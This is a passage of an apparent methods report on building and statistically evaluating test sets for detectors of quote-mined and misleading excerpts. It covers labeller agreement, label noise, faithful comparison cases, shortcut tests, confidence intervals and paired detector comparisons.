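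Other comparisons show a similar pattern. Lim (2018), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Only 10 percent of the statements had been checked by both outlets. They agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two outlets on false and misleading statements by Trump. The *Post* had checked 77.4 percent of the statements that PolitiFact checked. The study found moderate agreement on how deceptive the statements were and no disagreement on the basic verdict.

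Fact-checkers seem to agree well on whether something is basically wrong and less well on how wrong it is. "Missing context" often falls in the part of the scale where they agree less. A search found no study of how often they agree on that rating.

### How often labellers agree

The simplest measure of agreement between two labellers is the share of cases to which they give the same label. This share overstates their reliability when one label is very common. Fact-check archives contain mostly misleading posts, so two people who labelled almost every case "distorting" without reading it would agree almost every time.

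Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here, p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it matches chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

Suppose two people label two batches of 100 cases and agree on 80 in each.

| | Mostly distorting | Evenly mixed |
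|---|---|---|
| Both choose "distorting" | 70 | 40 |
| Both choose "faithful" | 10 | 40 |
| Only the first labeller chooses "distorting" | 12 | 12 |
| Only the second labeller chooses "distorting" | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.60 |

In the first batch, one labeller chooses "distorting" for 82 cases and the other for 78. By chance, they would both choose it in 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64 of cases and both choose "faithful" in 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.04, which gives p_e = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38. The same 80 percent agreement is much less impressive here than in the mixed batch. Builders should publish the four counts along with kappa, because neither kappa nor the percentage shows which label had less agreement.

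#### AVeriTeC

For AVeriTeC, a second set of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a free-marginal kappa of 0.619. This version of kappa assumes that guessing would produce each class equally often, so with four classes the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.25. The result implies that the annotators gave the same verdict on about 71 of the 100 claims, since 0.25 + 0.619 × 0.75 = 0.71.

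Schlichtkrull and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.503, which is lower than the free-marginal kappa. Fleiss' version estimates chance agreement from how often the annotators used each class, and chance agreement is more likely here because most claims in the dataset are refuted. They prefer the free-marginal version for unbalanced data and call the agreement substantial.

At its usual frequency, the class that includes cherry-picking would make up only about six of the 100 claims, too few to tell whether people agree on it.

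#### VeriTaS

Rothermel and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with their software on integrity, the overall score, for 97.5 percent of 204 claims. On context coverage, the annotators and the software disagreed about only one claim, but because so few claims fail on it, kappa could be anywhere from zero to high. For example, if the software had marked one claim as failing and the annotators had marked none, observed and chance agreement would be equal and kappa would be 0.

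On the finer seven-point scale, agreement on context coverage falls to 77.6 percent. In the first phase of the evaluation, the researchers discarded annotations whose scores differed by more than 1 on the scale from −1 to 1. This may have removed some of the hardest claims before anyone measured agreement.

#### The effect of practice

Agreement between labellers can improve with practice. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people decide whether each of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. The labellers completed two practice rounds and discussed their disagreements before labelling the rest independently. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round. It was 0.86 for labels given with high confidence. Judging quotations is a different task, but the gain is large enough to justify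 a practice round on cases that will not be in the test set. Recording each labeller's confidence is also worthwhile.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Recall is the share of distorting excerpts that a detector flags. If some excerpts labelled distorting are actually faithful, a detector that correctly leaves them unflagged gets a lower recall score.

Let R be the detector's true recall, F its false-alarm rate, and e the share of cases labelled distorting that are really faithful. Out of N cases with that label, (1 − e)N are truly distorting, and the detector flags R(1 − e)N of them. The other eN are faithful, and it wrongly flags FeN of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

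measured recall = (1 − e)R + eF

With R = 0.90, F = 0.10 and e = 0.15, measured recall is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78. The detector catches 90% of distorting excerpts, but the wrong labels make it appear to catch only 78%.

| Share of wrong labels, e | Measured recall if R = 0.90 and F = 0.10 | Measured recall of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
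| 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Wrong labels also favor detectors that flag too much. Suppose another detector has the same true recall of 0.90 but a false-alarm rate of 0.40. With e = 0.15, its measured recall is 0.765 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.825. The detector with fewer false alarms measures only 0.78, so a comparison on recall alone would rank the worse detector higher.

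The opposite error, labelling a distorting case as faithful, affects the measured false-alarm rate. If a share g of the cases labelled faithful are really distorting, the measured rate is (1 − g)F + gR. With g = 0.05 and the first detector's values, it rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

A builder who knows e and F can correct the score by solving the formula for R:

R = (measured recall − eF) / (1 − e)

A builder can estimate e by having careful labellers recheck a random sample of the cases labelled distorting. If 6 of 40 are actually faithful, e is about 0.15, though a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error. F should be estimated from faithful cases whose labels are reliable.

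The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to how difficult a case is for the detector. This is probably not quite true, because cases that confuse people may well confuse software. If the detector flagged half of the wrongly labelled cases instead of a tenth, its measured recall would be 0.765 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.84. A perfect detector would score 0.85, so a detector that shares the labellers' mistakes could score almost as well as one that makes none. The correction would also overestimate the detector's true recall, giving about 0.97 instead of 0.90.

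The value of e depends on how the builder assigns labels. If the builder labels every case rated "missing context" as distorting without reading further, e is the share of faithful excerpts among those cases. Old flood footage and bare statistics would add a different kind of error that the formula does not cover, because they are neither distorting excerpts nor faithful ones.

### Reducing the errors

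Having two people label each case exposes many mistakes. Suppose each person labels 10 percent of cases wrongly and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 cases, both would be right on 81, both would be wrong on 1, and they would disagree on 18, which the builder would then know to check.

If a third person with the same error rate then settled those 18, about 1.8 would be labelled wrongly. Adding the one error that nobody noticed gives 2.8 errors instead of 10. This takes 218 judgements for 100 cases, and each may require someone to read a long transcript. The benefit shrinks if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they have all read the fact-check first.

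The third person should see the reasons behind both labels. Rothermel and colleagues required a written explanation for every judgement, and annotators who were unsure also had to say why. The explanations may show that one person missed a sentence, and the answer is then clear. If both relied on the same sentence but understood it differently, "disputed" is usually a better label than a forced choice.

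Dropping disputed cases removes doubtful labels, but it can make the test too easy. Suppose a set has 80 clear distorting excerpts and 20 disputed ones that the builder would otherwise have labelled distorting. A detector that flags 95 percent of the clear cases and 60 percent of the disputed ones would score 88 percent on the whole set, but 95 percent if the builder dropped the disputed cases and tested it only on the clear ones.

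In the VeriTaS sample that people checked, discarding claims on which the language models strongly disagreed removed only 3 of 207 claims and barely changed agreement with the human annotators (97.6 percent before and 97.5 percent after). The sample covered all kinds of misinformation, so a set made entirely of contested quotations could lose far more.

Builders can instead keep every case and publish the fraction of labellers who chose each label. If three of five labellers call an excerpt distorting, the record would show 0.6. Builders can then score a detector's probability by its squared error, which is 0.01 for an answer of 0.7 and 0.16 for an answer of 1.0. VeriTaS similarly uses squared error to give credit for nearly correct scores. Five labels per case are expensive, though, and the fraction is unreliable if some labellers were careless.

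Non-experts could supply some of the labels. Soprano collected thousands of truthfulness judgements from paid online workers and found that they often matched experts' judgements, although quality varied with timing and experience. Such workers are well suited to judging the excerpt alone, since that step is about how an ordinary audience would understand it. Reading the full source takes more patience, so builders should expect to screen workers for it. Rothermel and colleagues recruited 46 people online, but only 24 passed a ten-question test and a review of their work.

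Language models are cheaper still. Metropolitansky and Larson prompted a model to judge whether a source sentence, read in context, supported a claim. Its answers differed from their own on 5 of 80 claims. An older model built for entailment differed from their answers on 12 or 32, depending on the setup. A language model could therefore serve as an extra labeller to flag doubtful cases. It should not decide the final label, especially if the detector uses the same model, because the two could make the same mistakes and those mistakes would be scored as correct.

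For a small test set, the best use of limited time is probably to have two people label each case without seeing the fact-check and a third settle disagreements. The builder can leave disputed cases out of the main score, publish them with everyone's labels and reasons, and report a second score that includes them.

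## Faithful excerpts as comparison cases

A detector that flags every excerpt has perfect recall, so it would get a perfect score on a test set made only of distorting excerpts. The test set also needs faithful excerpts, labelled under the same protocol, to reveal the detector's false positives.

Some real systems come close to flagging everything. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested UnivFD, a program that looks for traces of AI generation in single frames, on manipulated and authentic videos. When one suspicious frame was enough to flag a video, UnivFD flagged 81.3 percent of the videos that editors had recut from a single source and 78.3 percent of the authentic ones.

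The missing class can also distort a ranking. Rothermel and colleagues tested 22 setups of models and fact-checking systems on VeriTaS claims from early 2026. They measured squared error, where a perfect answer scores 0, a completely reversed verdict scores 4, and always answering "not enough information" scores about 1. Loki, a fact-checking system, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had an error of 0.080 on misleading claims but 3.195 on claims that were acceptable as presented. If only the misleading claims had counted, Loki would have come second, and Claude Opus 4.6 with an ordinary search tool, which had the lowest overall error (0.183), would have come ninth.

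Fact-checkers' archives contain few faithful excerpts because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look harmful. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3 percent of ClaimReview records yield a claim that is acceptable as presented, which would be about 1,200 of their 398,000 records. If a tenth of those concerned quotations, roughly the share in AVeriTeC, there would be about 120 candidates in dozens of languages, so builders have to find most of their faithful excerpts elsewhere.

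### Four sources of faithful excerpts

A search found no study that compares ways of collecting faithful quotations. The comparison below relies on reasoning and on results from related tasks.

A builder can collect other passages that news reports quoted from the Zelenskyy press conference. These passages have the same speaker as the misleading clip, and in both cases somebody thought the words worth repeating.

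News reports can distort quotations too, so each quotation needs a label. For *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) sampled 2,000 Korean news articles with quotations in their headlines. Journalism students found that 814 of the headline quotes changed the speaker's meaning.

A detector's main shortcut is to judge excerpts by their style. If every distorting excerpt comes from an anonymous account and every faithful one from a newspaper, it can tell them apart without reading the source. In *Not all Fake News is Written*, Sung, Boyd-Graber and Hassan (2023) paid online workers to judge whether 2,247 video headlines on Facebook represented their videos. About 15 percent of all the headlines were misleading, compared with 29 percent of those from outlets that existed only as websites. Removing the outlet's name helps prevent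 this shortcut, as does putting all the framings into the same form, such as a one-sentence caption.

A builder can make faithful comparison cases by cutting other passages of about 18 seconds from the same part of the press conference, so that a detector can't infer the label from length or position. The Zelenskyy clip starts mid-sentence, so some of the faithful passages should too. Otherwise, a detector could flag any clip that starts with a sentence fragment.

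Song and colleagues' results suggest that material from the same source is hard to tell apart and so makes a good test. They trained a model to place each headline quote close to its match in the article and far from another quote in the same article. Without those same-article contrasts, the model's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.77 to 0.67. The contrasts were used in training rather than testing, but in either case a model probably has to use meaning to distinguish quotes on the same topic.

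Most randomly chosen passages are dull and imply nothing that anyone would share. The builder has to write a caption for each, and captions by one person may sound alike, so a model could pick out the faithful excerpts by caption style. It could also rely on familiarity, because the viral clip is better known than the passages around it.

A faithful comparison case can use the same excerpt with an honest caption. The speaker, topic, wording and fame of the quotation stay the same, and only the implied claim changes, as with the milder readings of Obama's and Trump's remarks.

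The obvious honest caption may not work if the clip alone does not support it. For example, the full answer supports the caption "Zelenskyy said Americans would have to fight if Ukraine lost and Russia attacked NATO", but the clip does not, because it omits the condition. The labelling protocol rejects this pairing as a sound claim with a badly chosen excerpt. "Zelenskyy said it would be horrible for Americans to die in a war" is a better caption, since both the clip and the full answer support it.

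The remaining shortcut is the caption itself. Honest captions tend to be milder, so a detector could flag whatever sounds alarming.

**Fact-checks that confirm a quotation.** In these cases, someone doubted a real quotation and a fact-checker found it fair. The remarks are often surprising, so including them makes it harder to score well on the test by flagging anything alarming. Fact-checkers have reviewed both these excerpts and the distorting ones, which makes the two classes more similar in fame, but their speakers and topics will usually differ. The builder also has to compare each excerpt with its source, as with Snopes's "correct attribution" rating.

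| Source of faithful excerpts | Speaker | Topic | Fame | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of the same event | Same | May differ | Distorting excerpt usually better known | Reporters write differently from people who post clips |
| Matched passages | Same | May differ | Distorting excerpt usually better known | Builder writes the faithful captions |
| Same excerpt, honest caption | Same | Same | Same | Honest captions may sound milder |
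| Confirming fact-checks | Usually differs | Usually differs | Similar | Fairly similar |

Repeating each distorting excerpt with an honest caption is a good default, because it removes the most shortcuts a detector could use. A builder can then score the two versions as a pair, giving credit only if the detector flags the distorting one and passes the faithful one. A detector that flags everything would get no pairs right, and one that guesses at random would get a quarter. The set should also include confirmed quotations and matched passages, because the pairs alone would contain no quotation that had only ever been used fairly.

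### Testing for shortcuts

The basic test is to run the detector on the excerpt and its framing without the full source. In a properly labelled set, every excerpt, distorting or faithful, supports its implied claim when read alone. The detector therefore has no sound basis for telling the classes apart, and its recall should roughly equal its false-alarm rate.

Suppose it flags 70 percent of the distorting excerpts and 30 percent of the faithful ones without seeing any source. Something other than the missing context is revealing the label, or the detector remembers the cases from training. Further runs can narrow down the cause:

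- To test for style, give the detector only the caption.
- To test for speaker and topic, give it only the speaker's name and a neutral description of the subject.
- To test for fame, count the web pages that contain the exact quotation and check whether the count alone separates the classes.

Sung and colleagues ran a similar test to check that their dataset had no such artefacts. VideoCLIP, a model that takes both video and text, reached an F1 of 0.16 from the headline alone, 0.17 from the video alone and 0.26 from both. They took the low scores on partial input as reassuring, but the result is weak evidence because flagging every headline would also give an F1 of about 0.26. A model that can barely do the task may also be too weak to find a shortcut. The test also did not cover outlets, since the models never received the outlet's name.

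A strong model is a better probe. Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict on 81.4 percent of the VeriTaS claims from early 2026 without a search tool, and on 90.5 percent with one. Half the claims were acceptable and half were not, and they were too recent for the model to have learned the verdicts in training. Some of this success is legitimate, because a model can recognise an implausible claim or an AI-generated picture without looking anything up. But in a quote-mining set, where each excerpt is supposed to be convincing on its own, 81 percent accuracy without the source would be a serious warning.

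If the builder can't remove a shortcut, they should report both the detector's main score and its score without the source. The difference between the two is a better guide than the main score alone to whether the detector uses context.

### VeriTaS's machine-corrected claims

Rothermel and colleagues balanced their dataset by applying the honest-caption method on a large scale. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the text of each misleading claim, using the explanation of what was wrong with it, and left the images and videos unchanged.

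The models generated about 32,000 corrected claims. Other models then checked that each text agreed with its media and that people might share it. A correction could fail the second check by being irrelevant or too specific, for example. These checks removed 7,300 claims, or 23.1 percent. The pipeline then scored the remaining claims in the same way as the originals. It discarded 3,100 because the scoring models disagreed and 178 because they still did not pass.

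About 17,000 corrected claims remained, although the reported removals would leave over 21,000. The check of text against media may explain some of the difference, but the researchers don't report how many claims it removed.

The released dataset has 12,453 acceptable claims, of which at most 147 are originals. About 99 percent of the class is corrected claims, so a detector that recognised machine corrections could label most of them correctly with little fact-checking. This risk is smaller because language models also reworded the misleading claims, so both classes contain machine-written text.

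The researchers looked for a stylistic shortcut by comparing two models' results on original and corrected claims.

| Claims | Number | GPT-5.2, correct | GPT-5.2, squared error | Gemini 3 Pro, correct | Gemini 3 Pro, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, original | 147 | 71.4% | 0.577 | 88.4% | 0.264 |
| Acceptable, corrected | 300 | 66.3% | 0.460 | 83.7% | 0.270 |
| Misleading, original | 300 | 82.0% | 0.189 | 74.7% | 0.349 |

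GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right about 5 percentage points less often on corrected claims than on original acceptable ones. If the models could recognize corrected claims by their style, they should have done better on them. GPT-5.2 did have a lower squared error on the corrected claims, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. Rothermel and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a shortcut, which is fair for models used without further training. They acknowledge that some corrections are wordy or unnatural and that a model trained on the dataset might learn to exploit this.

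Someone building a quote-mining test set can borrow the check on whether people would share the claim. "Zelenskyy answered a question about American aid" is an accurate caption, but nobody would spread it, and a set full of such captions would be easy. People should also review machine-written captions, because a model that corrects a caption may restore the missing condition, making a claim that the excerpt alone does not support.

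### Artificially made distortions

Builders who don't have enough cases can also create the distorting excerpts themselves. Yu and colleagues did this for EVID-Bench, a test set published in June 2026 that contains 222 manipulated videos, 72 made with AI tools and 150 edited by nine professionals. In 25 of the edited videos, the editor removed critical parts so that the rest gave a different or opposite meaning. Yu and colleagues call this selective omission, and it is the closest of their nine categories to quote mining.

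The tested systems had to search the web for the original footage and explain what was false. Each video had three to five points to find. On selective omission, the best model, GPT-5.5, found 72.9 percent of the points and fully explained 15 of the 25 videos (60 percent). The other eight models fully explained 36 to 52 percent. GPT-5.5's averages across all nine categories were lower, at 61.4 percent of points and 43.2 percent of videos, mainly because it rarely explained the AI-generated changes.

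The researchers filtered the videos using two of the models they later tested. For each edited video, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a summary and GPT-5.5 compared it with the false story the editor intended. If the summary did not match, the team revised or discarded the video. This check resembles the first judgement in the labelling protocol. But it selects videos that mislead those models, which may not be the ones that mislead people. Newer models may also detect the deception in some of the videos without searching.

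Yu and colleagues measured false alarms on 60 authentic videos with matching topics. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrongly flagged 5.0 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 16.7 percent. They give no figure for GPT-5.5, so its lead on the manipulated videos could partly reflect a tendency to flag more videos of any kind. False alarms were more common in casual videos and product reviews, perhaps because the models mistook routine cuts for manipulation. A quote-mining set should also include faithfully abridged clips, because otherwise a detector could score well by flagging every visible cut.

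The results provide little evidence about clipped speeches. The models received video frames, including any subtitles in them, but no sound, and politics was not among the six topics. Removing a scene from the middle of a video is also different from taking one continuous excerpt.

A builder who makes the distortions has the full sources, exact positions and certain labels, and can easily produce more examples. *RCMN* (2026) lists NewsCLIPpings, an automatically generated set of news images with mismatched captions, beside VERITE, a benchmark for the same problem. NewsCLIPpings has about 988,000 examples and VERITE has about 1,000. Mismatched images are not quote mining, but a program could cut up speeches just as quickly. However, invented distortions are less realistic because nobody has used them to persuade an audience. If the program always removed the sentence before the excerpt, developers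 would also learn to look only there.

A middle course is to search real publications for omissions that nobody has fact-checked. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a benchmark of news previews from trusted outlets, with the full article as the authority. It covers ten topics and excludes simple announcements, such as dates, because an omission there would rarely change the meaning. *RCMN* describes the benchmark as comparing the interpretation a preview supports with the one the article supports, much like the two checks for quote mining. Drawing all the previews from trusted outlets also makes it harder for a detector to judge a preview by its publisher.

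In 2023, Song and colleagues did something similar with headlines. Their final set has 814 quotes that changed the speaker's meaning and 786 that reworded it fairly, all from the same sample of articles. One headline dropped a condition, as the Zelenskyy clip did. The expert quoted in the headline appeared to say that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon, but in the article had said that the country might end up like Greece if it did not protect its finances.

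The set excludes headlines that repeat a quotation from the article word for word, so it cannot substitute for quote-mined examples. Its distorting headline quotes don't match any of the article's quotes in meaning, whereas a quote-mined excerpt matches its source exactly. The best model, whose F1 of 0.77 is now mainly of historical interest, often flagged fair headlines that combined two quotes, such as one that joined a complaint about prison-like conditions with another about bad food. Faithful excerpts that use ellipses would test whether current detectors make the same mistake.

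### Why class balance matters

A balanced test set makes it easy to compare detectors, but it can give a false idea of how useful they would be. Precision is the share of flagged excerpts that are really distorting. If p is the share of all excerpts that are distorting, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 screens 10,000 excerpts, of which 1 percent are distorting. It flags 80 of the 100 distorting excerpts and 495 of the 9,900 faithful ones. Only 80 of its 575 flags, about 14 percent, are correct.

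| Share of excerpts that are distorting | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

The 1 percent is an illustration, since a search found no estimate of how many circulating excerpts are distorting. If it were right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent before half the flags were correct. That is one mistake in every 124 faithful excerpts, so a detector with that rate would probably make no mistakes on a set of 50. Builders who care about precision therefore need more faithful excerpts than distorting ones, but the archives provide more distorting ones.

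Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to detect misleading cases. In one of Sung and colleagues' experiments, a model given only the video identified none of the misleading headlines but still had 83 percent accuracy, because most headlines were fair. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix of cases in this way. If a test set's builder publishes both, users can calculate precision for whatever share of distorting excerpts they expect.

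## How much a small test set can show

Few candidates can be scored, because each needs a readable fact-check, a copy of the misleading post, the full source and a settled label. At the loss rates that Rothermel and colleagues measured, 200 promising fact-checks would yield about 185 readable articles and 87 usable copies of posts. If the builder then recovers the full source for three quarters of the 87 and drops one case in twelve at labelling, about 60 cases remain. Those last two rates are assumptions, because there are no published rates for these steps. Under the same assumptions, a builder who found the posts for all 185 readable articles by hand would have about 127 cases.

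These totals are illustrative, and starting with 200 candidates may be optimistic. Only 192 of the 25,000 released VeriTaS claims fail on context coverage, and some of those probably involve no quotation. A realistic quote-mining set has tens of distorting excerpts, or perhaps the low hundreds.

### The margin of error on one score

Suppose a detector flags 48 of 60 distorting excerpts, a recall of 0.80. Another 60 excerpts from the same kind of search would probably give a different recall. A 95% confidence interval shows how far 0.80 could be from the true value. If we drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

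The Wilson interval suits small samples. With p as the observed share, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

If a detector catches 48 of 60 distorting excerpts, z²/n is 0.064. The 95% Wilson interval has its centre at (0.80 + 0.032) / 1.064 = 0.782 and a half-width of 1.842 × 0.0542 = 0.100, so it runs from 0.68 to 0.88. The detector might miss anywhere from 12% to 32% of distorting excerpts.

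| Distorting excerpts flagged | 95% Wilson interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| 48 of 60 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| 96 of 120 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 200 of 250 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

To plan a set, a builder can turn the usual approximation around. For a margin of d on either side of p,

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a proportion of about 0.80 to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 246 independent cases (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025). Halving the margin takes four times as many.

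The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. It does not account for wrong labels or for entire types of cases missing because their sources were lost.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The detector's recall on the fixed 60 excerpts is 0.80, apart from random variation in its answers. The Wilson interval is for recall on the wider population, which is usually what people want to know. NIST recommends stating which of the two a score refers to, because two systems can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider population.

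### Where the normal approximation fails

Many evaluations use a simpler interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on averages of large samples following a normal distribution. For 48 of 60 it gives 0.70 to 0.90, close to the Wilson interval, but it is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. If the detector flagged all 60 excerpts, the simple interval would have zero width, implying that the detector is certain to be perfect, while the Wilson interval would run from 0.94 to 1.

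Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated datasets with known true scores, each containing 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the results, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one did well. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, was wider than necessary.

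For a Bayesian interval, suppose every recall from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. After 48 successes and 12 failures, the distribution for recall is Beta(49, 13). Its middle 95 percent runs from 0.68 to 0.88, so the choice between this interval and Wilson's hardly matters here.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for sets of that size, but they don't give a minimum size for using it safely because that depends on the data. A quote-mining set will nearly always be small enough for their advice on small sets to apply.

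The false-alarm rate needs an interval too. If a detector wrongly flags none of 50 faithful excerpts, the Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate is 0 to 7 percent. If 1 percent of circulating excerpts were distorting and recall were 0.80, only about a tenth of the flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. About half would be correct at a rate of 0.8 percent, but showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.8 percent would take nearly 480 faithful excerpts with no false alarms.

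Scores such as F1 are not simple averages, so neither formula above applies. For these scores, Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of plausible sets of true and false positives and negatives from a Bayesian model, calculate the score for each set, and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors should be tested on the same cases, because a hard case is then hard for both, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. Detector A might flag 48 of the 60 distorting excerpts, for instance, and detector B 42.

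| | B flags | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 39 | 9 |
| A misses | 3 | 9 |

The detectors agree on 48 cases, which give no reason to prefer either, so the exact McNemar test uses only the other 12. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama, describes the method. If the detectors are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The chance of 9 or more heads in 12 tosses is 299/4,096, or 0.073. Doubling that to allow for a lead in either direction gives a p-value of 0.15.

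By the usual threshold of 0.05, the test has not established that A is better. With a 10 to 2 split, the p-value would have been 0.04. It would be just as wrong to conclude that the detectors are equal. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is the number of cases that only A gets right, and c is the number that only the other system gets right. With b = 9 and c = 3 out of 60 cases, A leads by 10 points, with a standard error of 5.6 points and a 95% interval from −1 to 21. Treating the two results as if they came from different excerpts would widen the interval to −5 to 25. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable for small paired samples, so the interval is only a rough guide.

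Miller's sample-size formula shows how many cases would probably settle the matter:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here d is the true difference and v is the variance of the case-by-case differences. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 threshold. If the detectors disagree on 20 percent of cases and differ by 10 points, v is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 and n is about 150 cases. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 620.

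The builder should run the same comparison on the faithful excerpts. Otherwise, a detector could win just by flagging more of everything.

#### Several comparisons at once

Five detectors make ten pairs to compare, and one pair may well show a significant difference by chance. Holm's method, a common correction, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first failure. A 10 to 2 split would no longer be significant. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every pair, so users cannot quietly limit it to the comparisons they want to report.

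*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses even smaller sets, with groups of 18 or 20 items. It applies exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction. It also marks which comparisons the researchers had fixed in writing before collecting the main results, and test set builders can easily do the same.

#### Running the detector more than once

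The same work also includes a retest of Claude Opus 5 on one group of 18 flawed items. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Many verdicts can change while the total stays nearly the same, so if two detectors are each run only once, they may disagree on items where another run would reverse the result.

Averaging several runs per case reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gain is limited because repeated runs provide no information about excerpts outside the set, so running 60 cases ten times is not equivalent to running 600 different cases.

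### Duplicates and shared sources

All the calculations so far treat each case as independent, but cases in fact-check archives often are not. Altuncu and colleagues found 7,327 fact-checks in their dataset that covered a claim another outlet had also checked. These fact-checks covered 2,977 different claims, or about 2.5 fact-checks per claim. They also summarise work by Quelle and colleagues (2024), who estimated that 10.26 percent of claims in a multilingual collection had been checked more than once. Viral clips probably attract more repeat checks, as the Zelenskyy clip did.

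Altuncu and colleagues matched claims by comparing embeddings. They used a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 pairs to choose a similarity threshold at which 95 percent of the matches were correct. They did not check the final matches by hand, and they expect both false matches and missed ones.

Builders of a quote-mining set have a better way to identify duplicates, because they have recorded where each excerpt sits in its source. If two excerpts overlap in the same recording and imply the same claim, they are one case. This test works even when the articles describe the clip in very different words or in different languages. The merged record can keep every outlet's rating and links.

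Merging does not remove all dependence. A two-hour press conference may yield three different distorting excerpts, and a detector that handles the transcript badly may miss all three. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of cases per source, and r is the correlation between results from the same source. The cases can be treated as independent when r = 0, while at r = 1 the detector gets all of a source's cases right or all of them wrong.

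With three cases per source and a correlation of r = 0.5 between cases from the same source, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Sixty cases from 20 sources then give as much information as 30 independent cases, and the interval around a recall of 0.80 widens from 0.68–0.88 to 0.63–0.90.

Cutting more excerpts from the same speeches soon stops helping, as the formula shows for 20 sources and r = 0.5.

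| Cases per source | Total cases | Equivalent number of independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 27 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 10 | 200 | 36 |

These 20 sources can never be worth more than 40 independent cases, no matter how many excerpts the builder adds from them. Ten more sources with one excerpt each would add 10 independent cases.

#### How strong the correlation is

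A search found no estimate of the correlation r for quotations, and r varies widely for other kinds of test items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports an r of about 0.74 for maths problems made by varying the same template, but only about 0.04 for tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories.

In the maths results, high correlation between problems from the same template made scores less reliable. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. With 100 problems from 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

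Excerpts from one speech are probably less alike than variants of one maths problem, but they share a speaker, a topic and a transcript. Until someone measures r, 0.5 is a cautious working value. A builder can estimate r from the first detectors tested, as the share of variation in results that is between sources. Qiu advises using at least 15 sources with several cases each, because estimates from fewer were much less reliable. The value of r could be different for another detector.

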